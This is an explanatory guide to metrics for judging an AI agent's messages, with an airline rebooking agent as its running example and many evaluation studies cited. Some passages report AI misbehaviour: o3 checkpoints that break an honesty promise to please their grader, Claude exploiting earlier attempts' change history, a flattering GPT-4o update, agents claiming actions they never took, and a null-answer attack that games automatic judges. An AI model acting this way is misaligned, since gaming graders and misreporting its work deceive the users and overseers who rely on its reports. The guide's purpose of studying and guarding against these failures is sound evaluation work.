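# Choosing metrics to judge whether an agent's messages are better: quality scores, task completion, latency and explicit feedback

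## What is being compared and the four ways of measuring it

An AI agent is a system that talks with a user and can also act for them, for example by searching, editing files or changing a booking. Most current agents run on a large language model. An agent's messages are all the text or speech it addresses to the user. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers building on the company's current models, covers progress commentary while the agent works, questions that ask the user to clarify or decide, and the final answer. An interface may collapse the commentary once the final answer appears, so OpenAI advises developers to ask for a final answer that makes sense to someone who hasn't read the earlier messages.

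Developers change how an agent writes mostly by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. They commonly use four measures to judge whether the new messages are better: a score for the quality of the text, the share of tasks completed, the time users wait, and the ratings users choose to give. The problem predates large language models. The PARADISE framework of 1997 related user satisfaction to task success and to the efficiency and quality of the conversation.

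Suppose an airline runs a support agent that changes, cancels and refunds bookings by chat, and is choosing between two versions of its prompt. The model, tools and airline rules are the same for both. With the long version, the agent restates every detail and waits for a yes before it acts, then lists what it has changed. If a passenger asks to move a flight to Friday, it first confirms the passenger, flight, new date, fare difference and baggage. With the short version, the agent acts on the most likely reading of the request without asking first, then reports the change in one sentence.

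### What the agent says and what it does

The airline's prompts affect what the agent does as well as how it writes, because only one version waits before changing the booking. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of an attempt, including messages, tool calls and intermediate results, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

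Instructions that mention only wording can still change how well an agent does its task. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that Anthropic added to its coding agent's system prompt on April 16, 2026. The line capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20, attributing the harm to its combination with other prompt changes. A plausible explanation is that a model rereads its own earlier text as it works, so limiting its messages also shortens its working notes.

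Asking for more text can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* warns that requests for upfront plans or status updates could make the company's coding models stop before the work was done. The warning applies to versions before gpt-5.3-codex. Developers can prompt later versions for such updates.

A team therefore has to decide whether it is comparing texts or whole behaviours. To compare texts, it can keep everything before the message the same. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, have each candidate model write the next reply to the same stored conversation and score the results. This replay is controlled and easy to run, but it doesn't show what the reply would have led to. The team can also let the conversations run and vary only one instruction. The airline could add a third version that waits for a yes but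 writes tersely, which would separate the effect of asking from the effect of length. For the release decision, the two original versions are the right comparison because passengers get the words and the actions together.

### One message, one conversation, one user over months

The verdict also depends on the unit the team scores. *Mind the Goal* (2025), a paper on evaluating chatbots, defines a turn as one user query with its reply, a goal as one coherent intent that may take several turns, and a session as the whole interaction, which may contain several goals. A goal fails if any of its turns fails. If each reply has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a one-turn goal succeeds 95% of the time and a four-turn goal 81% of the time. Two agents with equally good messages then get different scores because one takes more turns. The airline's long version adds a turn to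 every request, so under this rule it must prevent enough later errors to make up for the added risk of failure.

A message that looks weak alone can improve the conversation. People who rank candidate replies for training usually see only the conversation so far. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. They instead judged each reply by the answer it produced after the user's next turn, and broke ties in favour of answering directly to discourage needless questions. With simulated users (language models that play the user), this method gave a 4 to 5% better match between the answers and what users had meant than standard labels did, on three base models.

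*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a conversation would continue after a reply and scores the whole conversation on task success, the amount of text exchanged, and a language model's rating of the interaction. When 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the model trained this way raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Document writing suits the method because most people start with a vague idea of what they want. An assistant's questions help less when the user already knows, like a passenger who has a flight and date in mind.

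Some effects appear only when the same people are followed for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, or to use no AI. The AI versions had identical instructions on tone and formatting. Participants consistently found the affirming version more helpful. Yet its users reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The gap is small, the outcome was exploratory, and an agent that rebooks flights would probably not affect friendships. Still, the ratings taken after each session favored the version whose users were less satisfied with something they cared about.

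That kind of reversal is rare, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who gathered 26 experts from online platforms and universities for *Evaluating for the Long Term*. They cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions mostly involve changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation and pricing. When Bing deliberately worsened its search results, for example, users put more effort into finishing the same tasks and gradually came back less often. The wording of an agent's messages seems closer to content quality than to most things a website tests, so the Netflix figure should only partly reassure the airline.

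A change can also improve messages on average while making them worse for a large minority of users. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that, for a user with average tastes, a response with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but that 42% of users prefer the response without the table.

### The four measures

A quality score comes from a person or a judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' messages. The rater usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and either rates a message on a scale or chooses between two messages. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes accuracy, relevance, clarity and coherence among the qualities to rate. The score is available before release, within minutes if a judge model produces it. Judge models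 cost more than programmed checks and much less than experts, but Anthropic advises calibrating them closely against human experts, so part of the human cost remains.

The task completion rate is the share of conversations that reach the requested outcome, according to a stated check. A program can compute the rate if it can inspect the end state, such as the airline's booking database; otherwise a person or a judge model has to decide whether each conversation succeeded. The result is ready when the conversation ends, and simulated users allow it to be measured before release. Each run costs little, and the main expense is writing the tasks and checks. Anthropic's standard for these is that two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Completion is harder to measure in live traffic because nobody has written down what each passenger wanted.

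Latency is the time a user waits. Software records it immediately for every message, at almost no cost, in both tests and live use. Deciding when to stop the clock takes more thought, because it can stop at the first text, the first useful content or the complete answer. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend measuring the time to the first token (a word or piece of a word) for users who watch the text appear, and the time to the complete response for agents that work in the background.

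Explicit feedback is a judgment a user deliberately gives, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer. It is available only once real users have the agent, and it costs the developer almost nothing to collect. Anthropic describes it as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, with few explanations. It can still catch problems that other methods miss. In early 2026 users correctly complained that Claude Code had got worse, though Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through its own use of the product or its evaluations.

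### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether the messages served the user, which nobody can measure directly. A proxy may be reliable while people only watch it and become unreliable once it is an optimisation target, meaning that people try to raise it through training, prompt changes or release decisions. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

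A mild form of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a version's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Versions that score two points above average are then, on average, only one point above average in true quality, because error accounts for half of the variance in the scores. A team that tries fifty prompts and keeps the top scorer gets a real improvement, but it is about half as large as it appears.

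Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms in their classification, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out. In the extremal form, optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal normally occur together, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the proxy. The causal form is an obvious danger for messages, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

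*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. The paper proves that the difference depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur, which is the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. Selecting hard for a high score tends to find those cases. If the rubric covers only the writing, one such case would be a polite, clear confirmation of a refund that never went through.

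### Noise, bias, missing dimensions and gaming

Noise means repeated measurements of the same version give different numbers. Agents vary from run to run, and vague rubrics make raters inconsistent. Quadrupling the number of independent conversations halves the typical error of an average.

Bias is error in a consistent direction. Collecting more data makes a measurement more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. Anthropic then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After the faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, it scored 95%. When a team compares two versions, bias does the most harm if it affects them unequally. If a clock reads a tenth of a second low for both versions, the error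 cancels out, but a judge model that favours long text gives the airline's long version an unfair advantage.

A measure can also be accurate but leave out something that matters. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, object that raters often award "helpfulness" scores without checking that the answer was correct or the task complete. Conversely, an agent can complete a task but give the user a poor experience, which a task completion metric would miss. In both cases the team needs a second measure, because refining the first won't capture what it leaves out.

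Gaming a metric raises the number without serving its purpose. A person or an agent may do it deliberately, or training or repeated selection may produce it unintentionally by favouring whatever scored well. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier attempts. User ratings have the same problem, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered people.

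### What to expect for the airline

Quality scores depend heavily on how much of the conversation the raters see. If they read only the first reply, they see a result in the short version and a question in the long one, and Zhang and colleagues' argument implies they will prefer the result. Raters who read to the end may score the long version higher for completeness or lower for repetition, depending on the rubric.

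Task completion should favour the long version when a passenger has two bookings or when "Friday" could mean two dates. For plain requests, the confirmation adds a step at which the passenger may leave without confirming. Let *m* be the share of requests that the short version misreads, *c* the share of those misreadings that confirmation catches and corrects, and *d* the share of passengers who leave without confirming. When *m* and *d* are small, the long version completes more tasks if *c* × *m* is greater than *d*. The completion check must compare the booking with what the passenger meant, because a check that looks only for a changed booking would pass every misreading. The completion rate also counts all failures equally, although a wrong seat is easier to fix than the cancellation of a non-refundable ticket. OpenAI advises having the agent stop to clarify before irreversible actions,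 which would justify a confirmation for the cancellation but hardly for the seat.

The short version should reach a complete answer sooner, but the long version may show its first text sooner because the agent can ask a question before changing anything. Neither figure includes the time the passenger spends reading the details and typing a reply, unless the airline measures from the first request to the finished booking.

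Ratings collected at the end of the chat will probably favour the short version, because it requires less effort from people. But a passenger may leave a thumbs-up and discover four days later that the ticket is for the wrong Friday.

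## Scoring the quality of messages

A quality score is often the first metric a team has. The team writes a rubric and decides whether raters will score messages one at a time or compare them in pairs. People then label a sample, and the team measures how closely a judge model's labels match theirs. If the match is close enough, the team can use the model to score thousands of messages.

### Writing the rubric

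A rubric replaces words such as "clear" and "helpful" with properties that two people could check and agree on. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that answers from a knowledge base. "Accurate" means that the retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the bot declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. "Helpful" means that the bot replies within five seconds, gives next steps and avoids jargon. Programs can check some of these properties, such as response time or the presence of a citation, so people and judge models can spend their time on the rest.

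At the airline, a program can check whether a message names the flight and the new date, but a reader has to judge whether a passenger would understand the fare difference, or whether the agent asked for something it could have looked up in the booking.

A careless rubric can decide the comparison before anyone rates a message. The long version will win if the criterion is "restates all booking details", and the short one will win if it is "uses as few words as possible". Either could win under "After reading this, the passenger knows what changed and what it cost". It helps to write the criteria before reading any output from the two versions.

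The team also has to choose between general criteria and criteria for particular cases. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that book appointments and handle prescriptions for simulated patients. It applies the same 102 clinician-reviewed criteria to every conversation, so a new scenario needs no new rubric. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on 130 tasks, each with about five pass-or-fail criteria of its own, such as whether the agent reserved a table for the right number of people. Task-specific criteria are more precise because they contain the right answer, but someone has to write them for every task. The airline could use general criteria for wording and add specific ones for the few dozen requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

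A more detailed rubric tends to help a judge model, though not always. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on scoring agents' tool calls. For one pairing of judge and agent, replacing a free-form prompt with separate criteria brought the scores 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to those of a programmed check. For a second pairing, the gain was smaller, and on hard requests the separate criteria moved the scores further from the check's.

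Scoring each criterion and type of request separately also reveals declines that an average hides. When Commey added generic rules to a small model's prompt, the number of replies that met the citation requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. Other prompt changes in the same experiment improved data extraction, so a combined score could have stayed the same.

### Scales and pairwise choices

Rating scales often run from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two messages written for the same request. Commey notes that people often agree with each other more in pairwise choices, because choosing is easier than grading.

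Judge models are more easily swayed by a reply's style when they compare two replies than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of replies from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and recorded which reply each judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing reply to be more confident, wordier or more flattering, and had the judges evaluate the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the replies directly, but in only 9% when they scored each reply separately on a seven-point scale.

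A likely reason is that two replies shown side by side always differ in some way, and if they are equally good, the difference is style. Tripathi and colleagues also built pairs of replies that followed their instructions equally well. Judges using the scale gave both replies the same score in 85 to 93% of these pairs. When judges had to compare the two replies directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties.

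The four judges in that study were open models from 2024, two of them very small, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current judges. A scale has a weakness too, because it will miss a small improvement if most messages get a 6. When two prompts produce similar messages, it is reasonable to run both methods and have someone read the messages on which they disagree.

### Labelling a sample and measuring agreement

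For an early-stage system, Commey suggests at least 100 test examples that deliberately include edge cases, and a sample that people review to calibrate the judge. Raters should see the same material as the judge, with each message shown complete, because the speed at which text appears can affect a preference. At least two people should label the same messages, because their disagreement shows how much of the rubric is a matter of taste. If two careful readers agree on 75% of pairs, a judge model shouldn't be expected to match either of them on 95%.

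Raw agreement misleads when one label dominates. Suppose 95% of the airline's messages are polite. A judge that marks every message as polite agrees with people 95% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the politeness example both shares are 0.95, so kappa is 0.

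*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides real numbers for the calculation. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, people preferred the first reply 158 times and the second 145 times, and called 97 ties. With its best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 173, 162 and 65. Chance agreement is therefore (158 × 173 + 145 × 162 + 97 × 65) / 400², or 0.357. The judge and the people agreed on 71.0% of pairs, so kappa is (0.710 − 0.357) / (1 − 0.357), or 0.549. This is the highest kappa Soumik reports for any judge and prompt, and by convention it counts as moderate agreement.

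Ning and colleagues got a much higher figure, 0.89, when they compared their judge with people on individual pass-or-fail criteria. The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap. Their judge was given the answers in advance to questions such as whether a reservation is for three people, while there is often no right answer to which of two good replies is better. A team that wants a trustworthy judge may gain more by asking it narrower questions than by using a stronger model.

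Some published agreement figures are easier to achieve than they sound. Vatanparvar and colleagues report 79 to 93% "adjacent agreement" between their judges and clinicians on a five-point scale, which normally means scores no more than one point apart. Two raters scoring at random would reach 52%, and two who used only 4 and 5 would reach 100%. It is more reassuring that the judges matched clinicians about as well as clinicians matched each other. Even so, a judge could reach 79 to 93% without being able to tell a good message from a very good one.

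### Scoring at volume

How accurate the judge must be depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose it picks the better message with probability *a*, and its mistakes don't favour either version. If one version is truly better in a share *w* of pairs, its measured win rate will be *aw* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*). With *a* at 0.8 and *w* at 0.6, the measured rate is 0.56. The lead over an even split shrinks from ten percentage points to six, so the team needs nearly three times as many pairs to establish it with the same confidence.

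Extra pairs are cheap to compare with an automated judge. Soumik's best configuration cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, or $10 for 10,000, while Commey puts human evaluation at $1,000 or more per thousand items. A judge with random errors can therefore still be useful, because the errors average out over many pairs. A consistent preference for one version's style is a bigger problem, because adding pairs doesn't remove it.

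### What judge models favour

To measure such preferences, Soumik built 375 pairs of replies. In most pairs the two replies have the same content, so a fair judge would call a tie. Fifty pairs contain identical replies, to test whether the judge favours the reply shown first. Another 100 pairs compare markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) with plain prose, in both orders. In 50 more, one reply is a padded version of the other, usually much longer but with no new facts. In 25, one reply is the other cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer reply is better. The remaining 150 test whether judges favour text from their own model family.

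The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the suspect feature minus the share against it. A judge that always chose markdown would score +1, and one with no preference would score 0. Soumik queried the five judges between April and June 2025, so the results are for models now well behind the best.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs that people also judged |
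|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

Formatting had the largest effect overall. The judges' preference for markdown would be reasonable if readers shared it, so two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the two formats on 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. The study was very small, but even 70%, the top of that range, is lower than the rate at which four of the five judges chose markdown. For most judges, the preference was strongest on factual and mathematical questions and weakest on creative writing. Booking confirmations seem closer to factual questions than to creative writing, and the airline's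 chat window may not display markdown properly.

The judges differed more on length. Three favoured the longer text, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter. With only 50 pairs, Claude's length score of −0.12 could easily be chance. The paper lists a preference for brevity in every judge among its main claims, but its detailed results contradict this. A judge with a length score of +0.44 that never called ties would favour the padded text in 72% of verdicts, and somebody could easily attribute that lead to a better prompt. All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut version in 88 to 100% of pairs.

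Position hardly mattered on identical replies, with scores of at most 0.04, although earlier research had emphasised it. Order could still change individual verdicts. When Soumik ran each MT-Bench pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%. GPT-4o was inconsistent on close pairs but did not consistently favour the reply shown first. Running both orders is sensible when the messages are similar. On a test in which one reply was clearly better, however, doing so discarded correct verdicts and cut GPT-4o's agreement with the right answers by 11 points.

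Fixing one bias can worsen another. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but moved GPT-4o from neutral on length to a +0.26 preference for longer text. The team should therefore measure the biases again after any change to the judge's prompt. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, which the airline could do by converting both versions to plain text. People would then need to look at the real chat window to decide whether bullets help.

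Claims about a message can also change its score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges with cues that don't change an answer's content, such as a line saying it "has been carefully revised" or that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer, caused large drops in score, while the effects of favourable ones fell in a narrower range. An agent that ends its messages with "I have double-checked everything" adds this type of cue, whether or not it has checked.

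Xu and colleagues could also predict bad scores from the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Given one message that the judge would mark down unfairly and one that it would score fairly, their predictor identified which was which 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text. The method needs access to these activations, so it works for open models but not for those available only as a paid service.

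### Correcting for length

When a judge favours long messages, a team can estimate how much of a version's lead comes from length and subtract it. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, for example, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the benchmark's length-controlled win rate as using a fitted linear model to correct for length and instruction difficulty.

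A simplified version for the airline has one equation:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *d*

*p* is the probability that the judge prefers the long version's message, and *d* is how many more words that message has. Fitting the equation to the judge's verdicts gives *b*, the effect of each extra word, and *a*, the preference that would remain at equal length. Suppose *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.006. At a typical difference of 100 words, the right-hand side is 0.85, which is a win rate of 70%. At equal length (*d* = 0), it is 0.25, which is a win rate of 56%. Length therefore accounts for 14 of the 20 percentage points by which the long version's win rate exceeds 50%.

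The calculation needs comparisons with different gaps in length. If the long version nearly always writes 80 to 120 extra words, the data contain no pairs of equal length, and the 56% is an extrapolation. The airline's possible third version, which waits for a yes but writes tersely, would help supply such pairs.

More fundamentally, the equation treats all extra words alike. If the long version wins because it states the fare difference, which passengers want to know, the correction removes a real advantage along with the padding. It makes sense to report both the raw and corrected rates, and to read some messages if the correction changes the winner.

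### How people and training game the score

Automatic benchmarks can be gamed even when their results closely match human votes. With length control, AlpacaEval's results had a correlation of 0.98 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) then tested a "null model" that gave the same crafted answer to every question, and it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, two other automatic tests. The researchers assumed they could not see the test questions when they wrote the answer, so keeping the questions secret would not have stopped them.

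The attack is two years old, and its success against the judges of 2024 doesn't show that it would work on current ones. But it shows that a high correlation guarantees little. The 0.98 was measured on models whose outputs were attempts to answer the questions, and the relationship did not hold for a model that gave outputs of another kind.

A milder version can occur without anyone cheating. If the judge gives higher scores for bullets, padding and a confident tone, picking the highest-scoring prompt will favour them. The short version of the airline's prompt could win this way if its messages report every change with complete confidence, including changes based on a misreading.

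A few simple checks can help show whether the judge's scores are reliable. The team can include its own null message in every test, such as "Thank you for your request. Everything is in order." If that scores well, the judge is not scoring content. The team can also pad or reformat a sample of messages and see whether their scores change, as Tripathi and colleagues did. It can have people reread the top-scoring messages in particular, because choosing messages by score concentrates the judge's errors there.

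### Models that learn what their grader wants

The risk grows when the score is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The model might learn to write messages that serve users, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good messages, both produce the same text, so the score can't show which one the model has learned.

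*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether a model follows its grader's preferences. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's reversed the two preferences. The researchers then compared how the copies behaved in the same situation. If the model cared only about the task or the user, both copies would act much the same, but if it followed the grader, their behaviour would differ.

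They applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

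The gaps between the two copies are more informative than the levels, because the documents about promises probably made honesty more prominent in both copies' reasoning. A broader set of 14 coding tests, which used harmless preferences such as one style of quotation mark over another, also trended upward. In those tests, beliefs about what authorities other than the grader wanted had a fairly steady influence.

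The checkpoints were not products, and safety training might have changed the results. The effect also depends on context. Højmark and colleagues point out that in ordinary chat, a model could rely on a rough sense of what satisfies users, and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Rebooking flights with tools might resemble that training more than chatting does.

Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of the cases where it acts to please its grader. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two checkpoints discussed their grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42%. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well as a test either. Some models recognised the test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

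The promise test shows the risk of training an agent on a rubric that leaves something important out. If the judge rewards confident reports of success without checking whether they are true, training may teach the agent to report success even when it has failed. Evaluating with a different judge and rubric from those used in training will catch habits that only the training judge rewarded, but it works less well if the model can guess what the new judge rewards.

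### When every version gets full marks

A score stops being useful when all the candidates score near the top of the scale. Ning and colleagues had a judge rate the questions that seven agents asked users. The judge checked whether each question was specific, whether the user could plausibly answer it, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. Four agents scored 100 and the lowest scored 93.9, yet the seven agents completed only 26 to 48% of their tasks.

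The agents wrote good questions but asked too few. They had all been given a history of the user's activity, but only the user knew some details, such as the size of that night's dinner party. The best agent asked for 44% of those details, and the worst for 11%. A quality score covers only the messages an agent sends, so failing to ask a necessary question doesn't lower it. The samples were also small, with one agent asking only 11 questions in 130 tasks.

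Claude Sonnet 5's questions had a perfect format score. When Ning and colleagues told it to clarify open points before starting, its success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but the format score could not go any higher. That score also would not have shown that more than half of the information Claude then requested was unnecessary or repeated.

The airline's two versions may well tie in the same way, since current models rarely write unclear sentences about flights. Before relying on a rubric, the team can add defects, such as a missing fare or a vague date, to some good messages and check that their scores fall. If nearly every message still gets full marks, the team should use that rubric as a gate (a minimum condition that a version must meet) and look for a difference with another measure.

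Criteria about substance may show larger differences between models. In the tests by Vatanparvar and colleagues, the share of conversations with acceptable triage, meaning that the agent checked how urgent the patient's problem was, ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Agents often started booking an appointment without asking about symptoms. A judge could identify this failure from the conversation, but only because the rubric included triage.

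### Whether the message is true

When the agent tells a passenger, "I've refunded $240 to your card," a judge that reads only the conversation cannot check whether the refund was made.

The simplest remedy is to show the judge what the agent did. Vatanparvar and colleagues give their judges the agent's tool calls and the results, so the judges can tell whether the agent booked an appointment or only claimed to. The weakest models they tested sometimes reported actions they hadn't taken. The strongest models failed on safety or accuracy in only 1 to 3% of cases, and some of these failures happened because the models relied on tool results without checking them.

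A record of the tool calls still doesn't show what the user wanted. Verma and colleagues rewrote the same requests to be increasingly vague and compared their judges' scores with a programmed check that had the right answer. Without that answer, all six judges, whatever their size, agreed with the check at rates of 77 to 82% on the hardest requests. More capable judges did barely better, which makes sense if the judges lacked information, since no judge can tell which Friday a passenger meant when the request leaves it open. Giving the judges the right answer generally helped, but two of the strongest, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the check slightly less when they had it.

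Judges can also gather evidence themselves by querying a database, opening files or running code. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes their verdicts reliable. Four judge models evaluated completed agent tasks with full access to the results. They then repeated the evaluation with one false sentence added, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

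That sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then failed the agent anyway because the "expert" had failed it. In 67 to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred. Both Claude judges reversed more often when they investigated for longer. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

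Access to evidence is therefore necessary but doesn't make a judge independent. Judges seem more independent when the evidence is decisive. Code tasks with tests the judge could run produced fewer reversals than tasks involving files. Warnings and similar remedies reduced harmful reversals without eliminating them, but also made judges ignore correct notes.

An agent's own message may have some of the same influence, since "I've refunded $240" is a confident statement about the outcome. Brown and colleagues didn't test agents' summaries directly, but they found that the false note kept about half its effect when they placed it midway through the transcript as if the agent had written it.

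This suggests splitting the judge's work in two. The judge first sees the tool calls and the booking database, without the agent's messages or anyone's earlier opinion, and lists what changed. It then compares the agent's claims with that list. A program can compare amounts, dates and booking codes, but the judge is still needed for claims that no single record settles, such as that the agent found no cheaper flight, which depends on where it searched.

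## Measuring task completion

The record used to check whether a message is true can also show whether the passenger got what they asked for. A program can often compute the task completion rate, which makes it look more objective than a quality score, but someone has to decide what the program compares. That decision can change the rate more than a new prompt does.

### Ways to check

A state check compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one a correct run would leave. This suits bookings and refunds. An information check looks for required facts in the agent's replies, such as a price. The team needs this check whenever a user asks a question, because answering it doesn't change the database. If the agent produces code, the team can run tests to check whether it behaves correctly. The team can also ask the user whether the problem is solved.

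Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for trusting such a check. The first, outcome validity, is that a positive result means the task succeeded. The second, task validity, is that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested.

Each kind of check can break the first condition. Tests miss cases. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, some agents passed with patches that did not solve the problem, and Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A state check will fail a good agent if the check's author overlooked an acceptable end state, and if it covers only the flight, it will pass a careless agent that wrongly changed the seat or baggage. Users' judgments can also be wrong because, although users know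 what they wanted, they can't see the database.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give the agent a database, tools to read and change it, and a written policy. The simulated customer follows a script that the agent can't see, and how closely such customers resemble real ones is a separate question.

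In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle with the refund going to her credit card, and change nothing else in the database. Its replies must also contain "54.04" and "41.64". The program scores the agent 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise.

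The agent can reach that end state by any route, which makes the check useful for comparing prompts. The same test applies to both of the airline's versions, even though their conversations with the same customer could be quite different. The tasks take effort to write because each script must lead to exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues revised the scripts by watching an agent attempt them, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. The final set had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

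Messages affect the score even though the program barely checks them. Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had failed. In 55% of them, the agent had put a wrong value into a tool call or had withheld or misstated information. A customer who is told the wrong price may cancel an order they would have kept, which leaves the database in the wrong state.

Other bad messages don't lower the agent's score. If the agent told Mei Davis that the return would save $41.64 and the exchange $54.04, the amounts would be swapped, but its message would still contain both strings. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent could issue the return without asking for confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still score 1. The airline's short version routinely acts without confirmation, so on τ-bench it would repeatedly break that rule without losing points.

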